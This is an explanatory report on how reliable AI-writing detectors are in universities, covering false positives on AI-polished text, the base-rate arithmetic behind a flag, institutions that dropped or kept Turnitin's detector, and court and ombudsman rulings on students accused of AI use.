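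The study tested published abstracts, not student essays. The texts averaged about 180 words, too short for Turnitin to score, and the study didn't include Turnitin. It used only one rewriting model and reduced each detector's result to a single score, although both detector companies also offer labels for partly AI-assisted text. Rewriting tools sold to avoid detection mostly succeeded.

### Light and heavy polishing

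In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) asked five language models to polish 300 human texts to different degrees. The texts included blog posts, emails, speeches and paper abstracts. They discarded versions whose meaning had moved too far from the original, then ran 12 detectors on the roughly 14,700 texts that remained.

In an "extremely minor" polish of one blog post, GPT-4o mainly added commas and capital letters and changed "then" to "than". Yet after extremely minor polishing by Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, Pangram flagged 42.6% of the texts and GPTZero 64.7%. Some detectors flagged lightly and heavily edited texts at similar rates. One version of RoBERTa flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% with major polishing.

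These rates depend heavily on the detection threshold and the model that edits the text. Saha and Feizi set each detector's threshold to classify the most texts correctly when half were human-written and half were entirely AI-written. The resulting thresholds were 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero, far below the 0.5 in the Notre Dame study. At these thresholds, GPTZero flagged 7.5% of the unedited human texts and Pangram flagged none. Llama-2-7B was a poor editor, since only 196 of its 300 "extremely minor" versions remained in the collection. On average, the detectors flagged texts with its extremely minor edits 45% of the time, compared with 25–32% for the other models.

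*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) also found that detection accuracy can depend on which model polished the text. One detector misclassified articles polished by LLaMA-3 70B but handled those polished by other models.

*SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detectors for scientific text, tested several open detectors on Saha and Feizi's collection. It used much stricter thresholds, which allowed only one false positive per 1,000 human texts. The table shows the share of polished texts the detectors flagged.

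| Detector | Extremely minor polish | Minor polish | Major polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens (Llama version) | 7.8% | 12.9% | 65.1% |
| *SnapJudge*'s text-only detector | 3.0% | 4.4% | 44.0% |
| Binoculars | 4.6% | 6.4% | 18.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

At these settings, most lightly polished texts pass, and the top two detectors in the table clearly separate light from heavy polishing. But EditLens flags extremely minor polishing far more often than the one in 1,000 allowed for human writing. The test didn't cover Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram at similarly strict settings.

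AI-edited text may also have different features from AI-written text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared 45,000 human and AI texts with 273,420 AI-edited texts. Predictability and variety of vocabulary best distinguished AI-written texts from human ones, while AI editing mainly changed lexical density, the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. A detector trained only on complete chatbot essays may therefore rely on the wrong features when checking edited ones. Human editing can also affect the results. Park and colleagues found that changes by professional editors could raise or lower a detector's score.

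### Grammarly and the North Georgia case

Many students use Grammarly to correct spelling and grammar, and they may not think of it as AI. Turnitin says that its detector is not tuned to target such corrections, and that "in most cases" it did not flag them when the company tested them on human-written documents. Turnitin doesn't publish how many documents it tested or how many exceptions it found. It also warns that the detector will probably flag text produced by Grammarly's generative features, such as drafting, paraphrasing and summarizing.

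Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited* says that in some documents, Grammarly has one tab for reviewing suggestions and another for writing with generative AI. The suggestions cover conciseness as well as spelling, so accepting them can change a student's wording even without the generative tab. *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI* (Spero, 2025), by Pangram's co-founder, describes teachers who allow Grammarly without realizing that it has become a full AI writing assistant, and who also use a detector that flags its AI features.

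The best-known dispute involves Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia. Young (2024) reports in *Can Using a Grammar Checker Set Off AI-Detection Software?* that a criminal justice professor gave Stevens a zero on a paper after Turnitin flagged it. Stevens says she wrote it herself and used only Grammarly's standard spelling and grammar checks. She also says that the zero lowered her course grade enough to make her ineligible for a state scholarship, and that the university put her on academic probation and made her pay $105 for a seminar about cheating. Her warning video on TikTok drew more than 5.5 million views.

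The university then emailed all students to say that Turnitin could flag tools that help with grammar and sentence structure, and named Grammarly. It also removed Grammarly from its list of recommended resources but later restored it. In *The Grammarly Girl*, a case study based partly on an interview with her, Stevens says the course syllabus prohibited AI.

The case can't show whether Grammarly caused the flag. Stevens didn't share the full paper with Young because she feared that other students would copy it. The professor told Stevens that a second detector, Copyleaks, had flagged the paper, but when she ran it through Copyleaks later, the result was "human text". Annie Chechitelli of Turnitin told Young that traditional grammar checkers did not set off the detector in the company's tests. Tricia Bertram Gallant, who runs UC San Diego's academic integrity office, doubted that a grammar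 checker alone would lead to an accusation. Both companies had an interest in how people understood the case, and Grammarly gave $4,000 to Stevens's fundraiser and hired her as a student ambassador.

The flag might have been an ordinary false positive unrelated to the corrections. Someone could test this by running the original and corrected versions of the paper through the same version of Turnitin's detector. If it flagged both, Grammarly was not the cause. If it flagged only the corrected version, the next step would be to see which words had changed.

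### Is a flag on AI-edited text a false positive?

Karr and colleagues interpret the same result in two ways. If the rules ban all AI wording, a flag on a refined abstract is a correct detection, and an unflagged one is a miss. If the rules allow AI to polish language, a flag puts an author who did nothing wrong at risk of punishment, and an unflagged abstract is the right result. The table applies both interpretations to the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 that Gemini refined without seeing the article.

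| Result | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 197 | 115 |
| Not flagged | 109 | 191 |

If AI polishing is banned, Pangram gave the right result for 197 texts and GPTZero for 115. If polishing is allowed, GPTZero gave the right result for 191 and Pangram for 109. Each detector's scores are the same in both cases, so which one made more mistakes depends only on the rules.

Karr and colleagues warn against calling the 64.4% a false-positive rate because that term, as in Turnitin's definition, covers only unedited human writing. But if a student's course allows AI editing, flagging an edited essay may lead to the same accusation as a false positive.

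Turnitin's reports have never had a category for text that a student wrote and a chatbot reworded. The separate category for AI-paraphrased text, which disappeared in August 2026, was for text that AI had both written and paraphrased.

Many courses have rules between the two extremes, allowing corrections but forbidding rewritten paragraphs. To help enforce such a rule, a detector would have to estimate how much AI changed the text, which EditLens attempts to do. Its developers, several of whom work at Pangram, had AI models edit human texts in many ways, measured how much each result differed from its original, and trained a model to estimate that difference from the edited text alone. On their test texts, it separated fully human writing from everything else with 94.0% accuracy, using a threshold of about 0.04. A version trained on a different measure separated fully AI-written texts from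 the rest with 96.4% accuracy, using a threshold of 0.96. A university could choose a threshold to suit its rules.

But people don't fully agree on how heavily a text has been edited. When three experienced annotators compared pairs of edited texts and chose the more heavily edited one, their agreement with each other and with the distance measures was only moderate, at about 0.67 where 1 is perfect. A single score also doesn't show where the edits are, so *MixDetect* (2026) tries to locate AI editing word by word.

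None of these tools measures how much of the thinking was the student's. Some researchers have tried to estimate this by measuring how well the student's request to the chatbot predicts the finished text, and giving the student more credit when it predicts the text better. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found an easy way to break this method. They added a few random ID strings to a request that contained only an article's title, and told the model to copy them into the text. Because the strings are very unlikely to appear unless the request supplies them, they accounted for most of the credit, and the request with just the title and the strings scored as more human than one that gave the article's key ideas.

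The same articles could average 85% or 15% human, depending only on which request was on record. A chatbot could also have written the request. Amin and colleagues show that, in such cases, any method that uses only the transcript can be wrong by half the contribution in question. They conclude that scores based on word probabilities need outside evidence of what the person added and how the text came about.

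## What does a flag prove, and how have universities and courts treated it?

An instructor can't calculate the chance that a person wrote a flagged essay from the false-positive rate alone. The calculation also requires the detection rate and the base rate, which is the share of all submitted essays that are AI-written.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, 1% of them written by AI, and the detector flags 90% of the AI essays and 1% of the human ones (its false-positive rate). It flags 90 of the 100 AI essays and 99 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 90 of the 189 flagged essays, or 48%, are AI-written, despite the low false-positive rate. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

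| Share of essays that are AI-written | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Chance that a flagged essay is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 90.9% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 95.7% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 70 | 97.5% |

The general formula is Bayes' rule. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, it is

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

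The rule is easier to apply to a single student in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the flag} = \text{odds before the flag} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

Here d/f is 90, so a flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote the essay by 90. The odds rise from 1:99 to 90:99 at a base rate of 1%, and from 1:4 to 90:4 at a base rate of 20%.

Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, so the accusation must be more likely true than false. With these error rates, a flag alone would meet that standard whenever AI wrote more than about 1.1% of the essays. Many decisions could still be wrong, since one flagged essay in 11 would be human-written if AI wrote 10% of the essays.

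### Can a university know the base rate?

Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, use the same error rates to argue against detectors in education. In their hypothetical set of 1,000 papers, a flag is right 47.6% of the time if AI wrote ten of them and 97.5% if AI wrote 300. They argue that a university can never know how far to trust a flag, because it doesn't know how many of its students' papers are AI-written. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* on AI detection makes the same argument to its staff.

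A university can still use the number of essays it flags to calculate the largest share of flags that could be wrong. If the false-positive rate is 1%, wrongly flagged essays make up at most 1% of all submissions, whatever share of essays is AI-written. According to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026), 9.8% of student work in the UK had an AI score above 80%, so at most about 10% of those high scores could be wrong. Turnitin (2026) reports that the worldwide share in 2023 was about 3%, so up to a third of the high scores at that time could have been wrong.

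This limit holds only if the 1% figure is accurate. Bassett and colleagues doubt that a rate measured on pre-ChatGPT papers applies to current essays. If the true rate on current essays were 5%, up to half of the high scores in the UK could be wrong. The false-positive rate on current writing is therefore the most important missing number, ahead of the base rate.

The false positive rate also differs between writers. Suppose a detector flags 20% of the essays a student writes themselves because their style is formal and repetitive. A flag then multiplies the odds that AI wrote the essay by 4.5 instead of 90. At a base rate of 10%, the chance that AI wrote it is 33%, compared with 91% for a typical student.

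The main reply to Bassett and colleagues is that teachers know things about individual students that the base rate leaves out. A student may have written the first two pages in class and talked through the rest in office hours. If the instructor puts the chance of AI writing at 1 in 200 before the check, a flag raises it to 31%. Another student may have told the instructor they hadn't opened the book, then handed in a fluent essay on it. If the instructor puts the chance at 30% before the check, a flag raises it to 97%.

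Bassett and colleagues reply that staff tend to look for such information only after a flag, and then find what they expect. An instructor who has just seen a high AI score notices the tidy lists, the em dashes and the word "delve", and takes them as confirmation. But the detector has already responded to the style of the text, so the instructor is counting the same evidence twice. Bassett and colleagues also object to comparing an essay with the student's earlier work, because people's writing changes with feedback, subject and stress. These are good objections to judging by style, but they are much weaker against evidence that doesn't depend on style, such as a draft the instructor read two weeks earlier.

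Their final, stronger claim is that no combination of detector results, style markers, changes from past work, missing drafts and confessions under pressure could ever make misconduct more likely than not. Their own arithmetic contradicts this, because if 100 of 1,000 papers are AI-written, a single flag gives a 90.9% probability that the flagged paper is one of them. A panel that doesn't know the base rate can't calculate the exact probability, but it may still have good grounds for thinking the base rate is well above 1%.

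Even a correct flag doesn't show that the student broke a rule, since some courses allow a chatbot to correct or polish a draft.

### Forty essays in a degree

If a detector has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, the chance that an honest student gets at least one false flag in n essays is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Essays submitted | At least one false flag, 1% rate | At least two false flags, 1% rate | At least one false flag, 0.2% rate |
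|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | – | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 6.1% | 7.7% |

A second false flag can bring a much harsher penalty than the first. Adelphi University in New York State sent one student to a workshop after a first finding of AI use, and Newsday reports that a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion.

The errors are probably related, because a student keeps much the same style from one essay to the next. In an extreme case, a detector might wrongly flag 20% of the essays by one student in 20 and none by anyone else. The average false positive rate would still be 1%, but each of the affected students would get about eight false flags over a degree.

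Eight flags could come from a regular chatbot user or from a student whose own style the detector often mistakes for AI, though a misconduct panel could easily take them as proof of regular chatbot use. The essays that passed would be important evidence, because the detector flags 90% of a regular user's essays. Over 40 essays, such a student should have about 36 flags rather than eight.

### When two detectors agree

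Some institutions tell staff to confirm a flag with other detectors. Bassett and colleagues cite Geneva College in Pennsylvania as an example, which also investigates every paper with a Turnitin AI score of 25% or more. If two detectors had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, the second flag would multiply the odds that AI wrote the essay by another 90. At a base rate of 1%, the probability would rise from 48% after one flag to 99% after two.

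But detectors are trained on similar examples and respond to similar features, so they tend to make mistakes on the same texts. Suppose the second detector flags 90% of the AI essays and half of the human essays that the first one flagged by mistake. Its flag then multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability only from 48% to 62%.

In the 2023 study of English learners' essays, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on at most about three.

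A second detector with different training can expose an error that only the first one makes, so disagreement between detectors is a good reason for doubt. Bassett and colleagues go too far when they compare asking several detectors to asking several phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. But an instructor who tries five detectors and reports whichever one flags the essay could raise the false-positive rate from 1% to nearly 5%.

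### Universities that dropped the detector

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023. *AI Detector False Positives Are Mathematically Unavoidable*, a blog post by the company GradPilot, gives the university's calculation. Vanderbilt had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in 2022, so a 1% false-positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. This treats all the papers as human-written, which is reasonable because students wrote nearly all of them before ChatGPT existed.

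Washington State University cancelled the detector in February 2026 but kept Turnitin's plagiarism check. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo from the vice provost to instructors, gives a similar calculation. The university had checked 148,547 assessments with Turnitin in the autumn of 2024, and a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. This is an estimate, not a count of students who turned out to be innocent, and it assumes that every assessment was human-written. If AI had written a fifth of them, the expected number would be about 1,190, or about 600 at the 0.51% rate that Turnitin measured on old papers.

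The memo's figure on hearings is better evidence of what happened to students. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the university's hearings about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was a detector result. Some of those students may have used AI, but their accusers put them through a hearing without enough evidence to prove it. Instructors brought these cases even though the university already had a rule against cases based only on a detector.

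Davis also objects that students can't see the AI score, so they can't raise a problem before the instructor does. The memo lists six large research universities that have banned Turnitin's AI detector from misconduct cases, including UC Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington. Some instructors at Washington State disliked how the university dropped Turnitin's detector. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) acknowledges that the detector disappeared mid-semester with very little warning, because the subscription came up for renewal then.

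Capilano University in Canada went further and ended its whole Turnitin licence in April 2026. Its *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) gives cost, privacy, equity and the tool's limited usefulness as reasons. The university had never enabled the AI detector.

Dropping a detector doesn't end accusations. Australian Catholic University abandoned Turnitin's detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective, and RNZ (2025) reports that internal documents show the university had known of problems for more than a year. Students there were still complaining online about accusations that September. One, apparently accused over a patient's recorded heart rate, asked "how am I meant to write someone's heart rate in a different way?" Without software, instructors rely on their own judgement, which can also be wrong. Davis cites a study in which even experienced AI users mistook at least 4% of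 human texts for AI writing.

### Universities that kept it

The California State University system paid an extra $163,000 for Turnitin's AI detector in 2025, according to Local News Matters (2025). One of its campuses, Fresno State, is piloting the detector by turning it on by default in every course that uses Turnitin. The campus tells instructors to treat the report as "a starting point, not a conclusion" and to talk with the student before assuming anything, and it allows them to ignore the report.

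The case for keeping a detector is that doing nothing also has drawbacks. Jim Samuel, an AI researcher at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually hard to be certain that someone used AI, but that it would be "very counterproductive" if students learned they could get top grades with it unnoticed. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, guidance from the law firm Steptoe, advises institutions not to act on a score alone, as does Turnitin itself. It recommends using detectors as screening tools and letting students challenge the detectors' reliability.

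Screening can work if the next step can clear an honest student. At a base rate of 10%, the detector in the first table flags 990 of 10,000 essays. If instructors talk to all 990 students, they reach 900 of the 1,000 who submitted AI writing, but they also have uncomfortable conversations with 90 honest students. Penalizing all 990 without talking to them first would punish those 90.

Screening also treats dishonest students unequally. Bassett and colleagues imagine a detector with no false positives that flags 23 of 50 laboratory reports but misses 11 others that AI wrote entirely. They argue that such a tool mainly catches students who lack the skill or a good enough chatbot to avoid detection. A university that never checked would treat all 34 students alike, but it would catch none of them.

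### Newby v Adelphi University

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, handed in a history essay at Adelphi University in November 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme for students with disabilities had helped him with it. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him, alleging that he had generated it with Grammarly. The court's decision, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), sets out the evidence on each side.

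Oelze cited a Turnitin AI score of 100% and wrote that Newby had admitted using Grammarly. Newby denied using AI and says he had told Oelze that a tutor, not Grammarly, helped with his grammar. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, and Newby sent the university the results, which gave a 0% chance of AI writing. The academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

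The next day, Oelze emailed Newby. He had expected LaCombe's office to make its own decision about the essay, and he suggested that Newby write back to say that AI had not written it. Newby appealed, and LaCombe rejected the appeal two days later.

In January 2026, Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. New York courts leave private universities wide discretion over discipline. They ask only whether a decision had a rational basis and whether the university substantially followed its own rules. Marber gave four reasons:

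- Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which the finding depended.
- Adelphi's rules promise an accused student an adviser of their choice, and Newby didn't get one.
- LaCombe did not consider the results from the other two detectors.
- LaCombe decided the appeal against his own decision.

Marber did not rule on who wrote the essay or on whether Turnitin's detector is reliable. The parents' two results were weak evidence of authorship, since a detector can miss AI writing as well as flag human writing. But a university that relies on one detector's score has no good reason to ignore two others. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs. Not every student has to sue. Wallace (2026) reported in October that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown had an F reversed on appeal (*Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in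 assignments*).

### Penalties that courts upheld

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, lost in two courts. In August 2024 he took an eight-hour exam that allowed course materials but no AI. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the graders compared his answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and several exact matches, as well as ideas the course hadn't covered. After a hearing, a university panel unanimously found that he had probably used AI, and the university expelled him. He also lost the right to stay in the United States as a student.

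A federal court dismissed Yang's lawsuit in October 2025, finding that the university had told him the charges in detail and given him an advocate, the chance to question witnesses and an appeal. In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion. Yang complained that the hearing panel had admitted an AI-probability score, but *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the panel did not rely on detector evidence. It relied on the graders' ability to recognize AI writing, on irrelevant sources and missing citations, and on inconsistencies in his testimony.

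Bassett and colleagues would reject much of this evidence. A standard question draws similar answers from people and chatbots, so a shared structure proves little, and an instructor who already suspects AI will notice the similarities first. Exact matches of distinctive wording are harder to explain by the question alone. The graders' ability to recognize AI writing is the weakest evidence, because nobody seems to have measured how often they were wrong. The appeal court had to decide only whether substantial evidence supported the panel's finding, not whether it would have made the same finding.

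Fabricated references decided a case in Dubai. Ali (2026), in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*, reports that a university dismissed a law student over his thesis, and that he argued AI-detection software could not provide conclusive evidence. Dubai's Court of Cassation rejected his appeal in October 2026. An expert had found nonexistent court rulings cited in the thesis, and doubts about detectors did not affect that evidence. Anyone can look up a reference, so this evidence resembles a plagiarism match more than an AI score. Bassett and colleagues also accept it, because submitting invented references is misconduct whether a person or an AI invented them.

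A wrong reference doesn't always mean a chatbot wrote the text around it. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes a marketing student at the University of Groningen whose bibliography contained AI errors. He said he had asked ChatGPT to reorganize the list after he finished writing, and produced an earlier version without the errors. The university still found fraud, partly because three references in the main text were missing from the bibliography and it concluded that AI had invented those as well.

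A judge at the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for education cases, searched for the three references himself and found a matching source for each. The student's earlier bibliography also showed that the false entries came from a late edit, so the court cleared him of fraud. Two other students lost AI cases in the same court that summer.

### Complaints to the ombudsman

In England and Wales, students can take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) after their university's procedures end. The OIA examines whether the university handled the case fairly and reasonably. The OIA's *Casework note* states that the university has to prove the accusation and the student doesn't have to disprove it. It tells decision-makers to understand the limits of detection software and weigh its results against other evidence. The table shows five cases from the OIA's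 *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a set of anonymised case summaries.

| Student | Main evidence against them | OIA's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student, essay | Detector report and a comparison with earlier work | Complaint upheld | The panel did not properly consider the student's planning notes or share all the earlier essays it used |
| International student, coursework | Turnitin flag, then a poor oral examination | Complaint upheld | The university relied on the oral examination alone, long after the student had submitted the work |
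| Student with a dissertation | The student's own admission in an oral examination | Complaint rejected, mark of zero stood | The student had not declared the AI use on the required form |
| International student, module assignment | Turnitin flag and a supposed admission | Partly upheld | The transcript contained no admission of unauthorized AI use, and the university never looked at drafts |
| Postgraduate, essay | Turnitin flag and false references | Settled, university offered to reconsider | The university did not explain why it rejected the student's earlier drafts and correct sources |

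The autistic student had pointed out that the same software had flagged another of their essays, which the university had accepted as the student's own. The student with eight flags is in the same situation, where the detector's repeated errors look like a pattern. The OIA reports that the university found no misconduct when it reconsidered the autistic student's case.

The two cases about admissions show why a student's exact words matter. In the dissertation case, the student agreed that the AI material had no reference, and the university also had draft notes and written replies. In the module assignment case, the student had said they used Google to look up synonyms because English was not their first language. The university reported this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA accepted the university's separate finding of collusion, because the student had received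 more help from another person than the proofreading policy allowed, but it recommended that the university consider the misconduct allegations afresh.

### What a student can show

The most common evidence of authorship is the version history that programs such as Google Docs and Word can save. If a student wrote an essay over six evenings, the history will usually show sentences appearing, moving and disappearing, whereas an essay pasted from a chatbot appears all at once.

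This hypothetical example illustrates how much such a record could help. At a base rate of 10%, the odds are 10 to 1 that AI wrote a flagged student's essay, a 91% chance. If 80% of honest students could produce such a record, but only 4% of those who submitted a chatbot's essay could, producing one would divide the odds by 20 and lower the chance to 33%. If 40% of the dishonest students could produce one, the chance would fall only to 83%.

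Faking a document's edit history is becoming easier. Students have always been able to retype a chatbot's essay, but typing it straight through leaves few of the deletions and rearrangements of real drafting. Bassett and colleagues warn that AI agents, programs that can operate a computer for the user, can now draft and revise a document over time and leave a history much like a person's.

An honest student may also have no draft history because they wrote on paper, worked offline or pasted the finished text from another program. Bassett and colleagues argue that a university should not penalize students for missing drafts unless it told them in writing beforehand to keep them. Even then, missing drafts support the accusation only to the extent that honest students normally have them.

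A student can be punished for how he responds to an AI-cheating inquiry, even if the university hasn't decided whether he used AI. According to eDiscovery Today's *Yale AI-Cheating Dispute* (2026), a Yale business student named Rignol told the honor committee that he had written his exam answers in Apple Pages. The committee asked for the file, and he sent it an hour later. It then asked him to bring in his laptop, and he asked whether he could bring it the following week. That evening the committee found him liable for "not being forthcoming", without deciding whether he had used AI, and Yale suspended him for a year. It later found that he had broken the exam rules and gave him an F. He sued, and Poets & Quants' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension* (2026) reports that a judge refused to block the suspension while the lawsuit continues.

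Some products are designed to record the writing process. With Turnitin Clarity, students write inside Turnitin's editor, and the instructor can replay the draft. Bassett and colleagues quote Turnitin's description of "insights into pasted text, typing patterns, and construction time". Grammarly Authorship runs while a student writes in another program and labels passages as typed, pasted or AI-generated. Both give a fuller record than an ordinary version history, but only of work done while the tool was running. Neither shows whether a student who typed a sentence composed it or copied it from a phone.

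Bassett and colleagues also worry that recording could change how honest students write. Students who know that someone may replay every keystroke might avoid rough first drafts, stick to safe structures and delete any word they have seen on a list of AI phrases. This is only a prediction, but it gives universities a reason to make recording tools optional.

Oral questioning tests whether the student understands the essay, which no file can show. It can still mislead, because a student can study a chatbot's essay and answer well, and a student who is nervous or working in a second language can answer badly about their own. The OIA tells universities to consider how much time has passed and to ask about the student's working methods as well as the subject. In the coursework case, the examiners asked only about the subject.

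Bassett and colleagues argue that a teacher may ask every student to explain their work as part of the assessment, and fail those who refuse. Once a student is under investigation for misconduct, however, they say the student has a right to silence, and the panel should not hold that silence against them. They are not entirely consistent, since they also call being unable to discuss one's own work "strong evidence" in an investigation. Routine questioning still has a clear practical advantage, because no student is questioned on the basis of a flag.

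A saved chat can also help if the student's message contains the whole essay and the reply contains only comments. It doesn't rule out an earlier conversation, perhaps with a different chatbot, so it is most useful alongside dated drafts.

All of this evidence comes from work that students did unsupervised. Davis concludes that universities should change their assessments instead of looking for better ways to investigate, and so do Bassett and colleagues. Davis recommends including secure elements in each degree programme and points instructors to the University of Sydney's "two-lane" system, which separates assessments that are secure against AI from those that are not.
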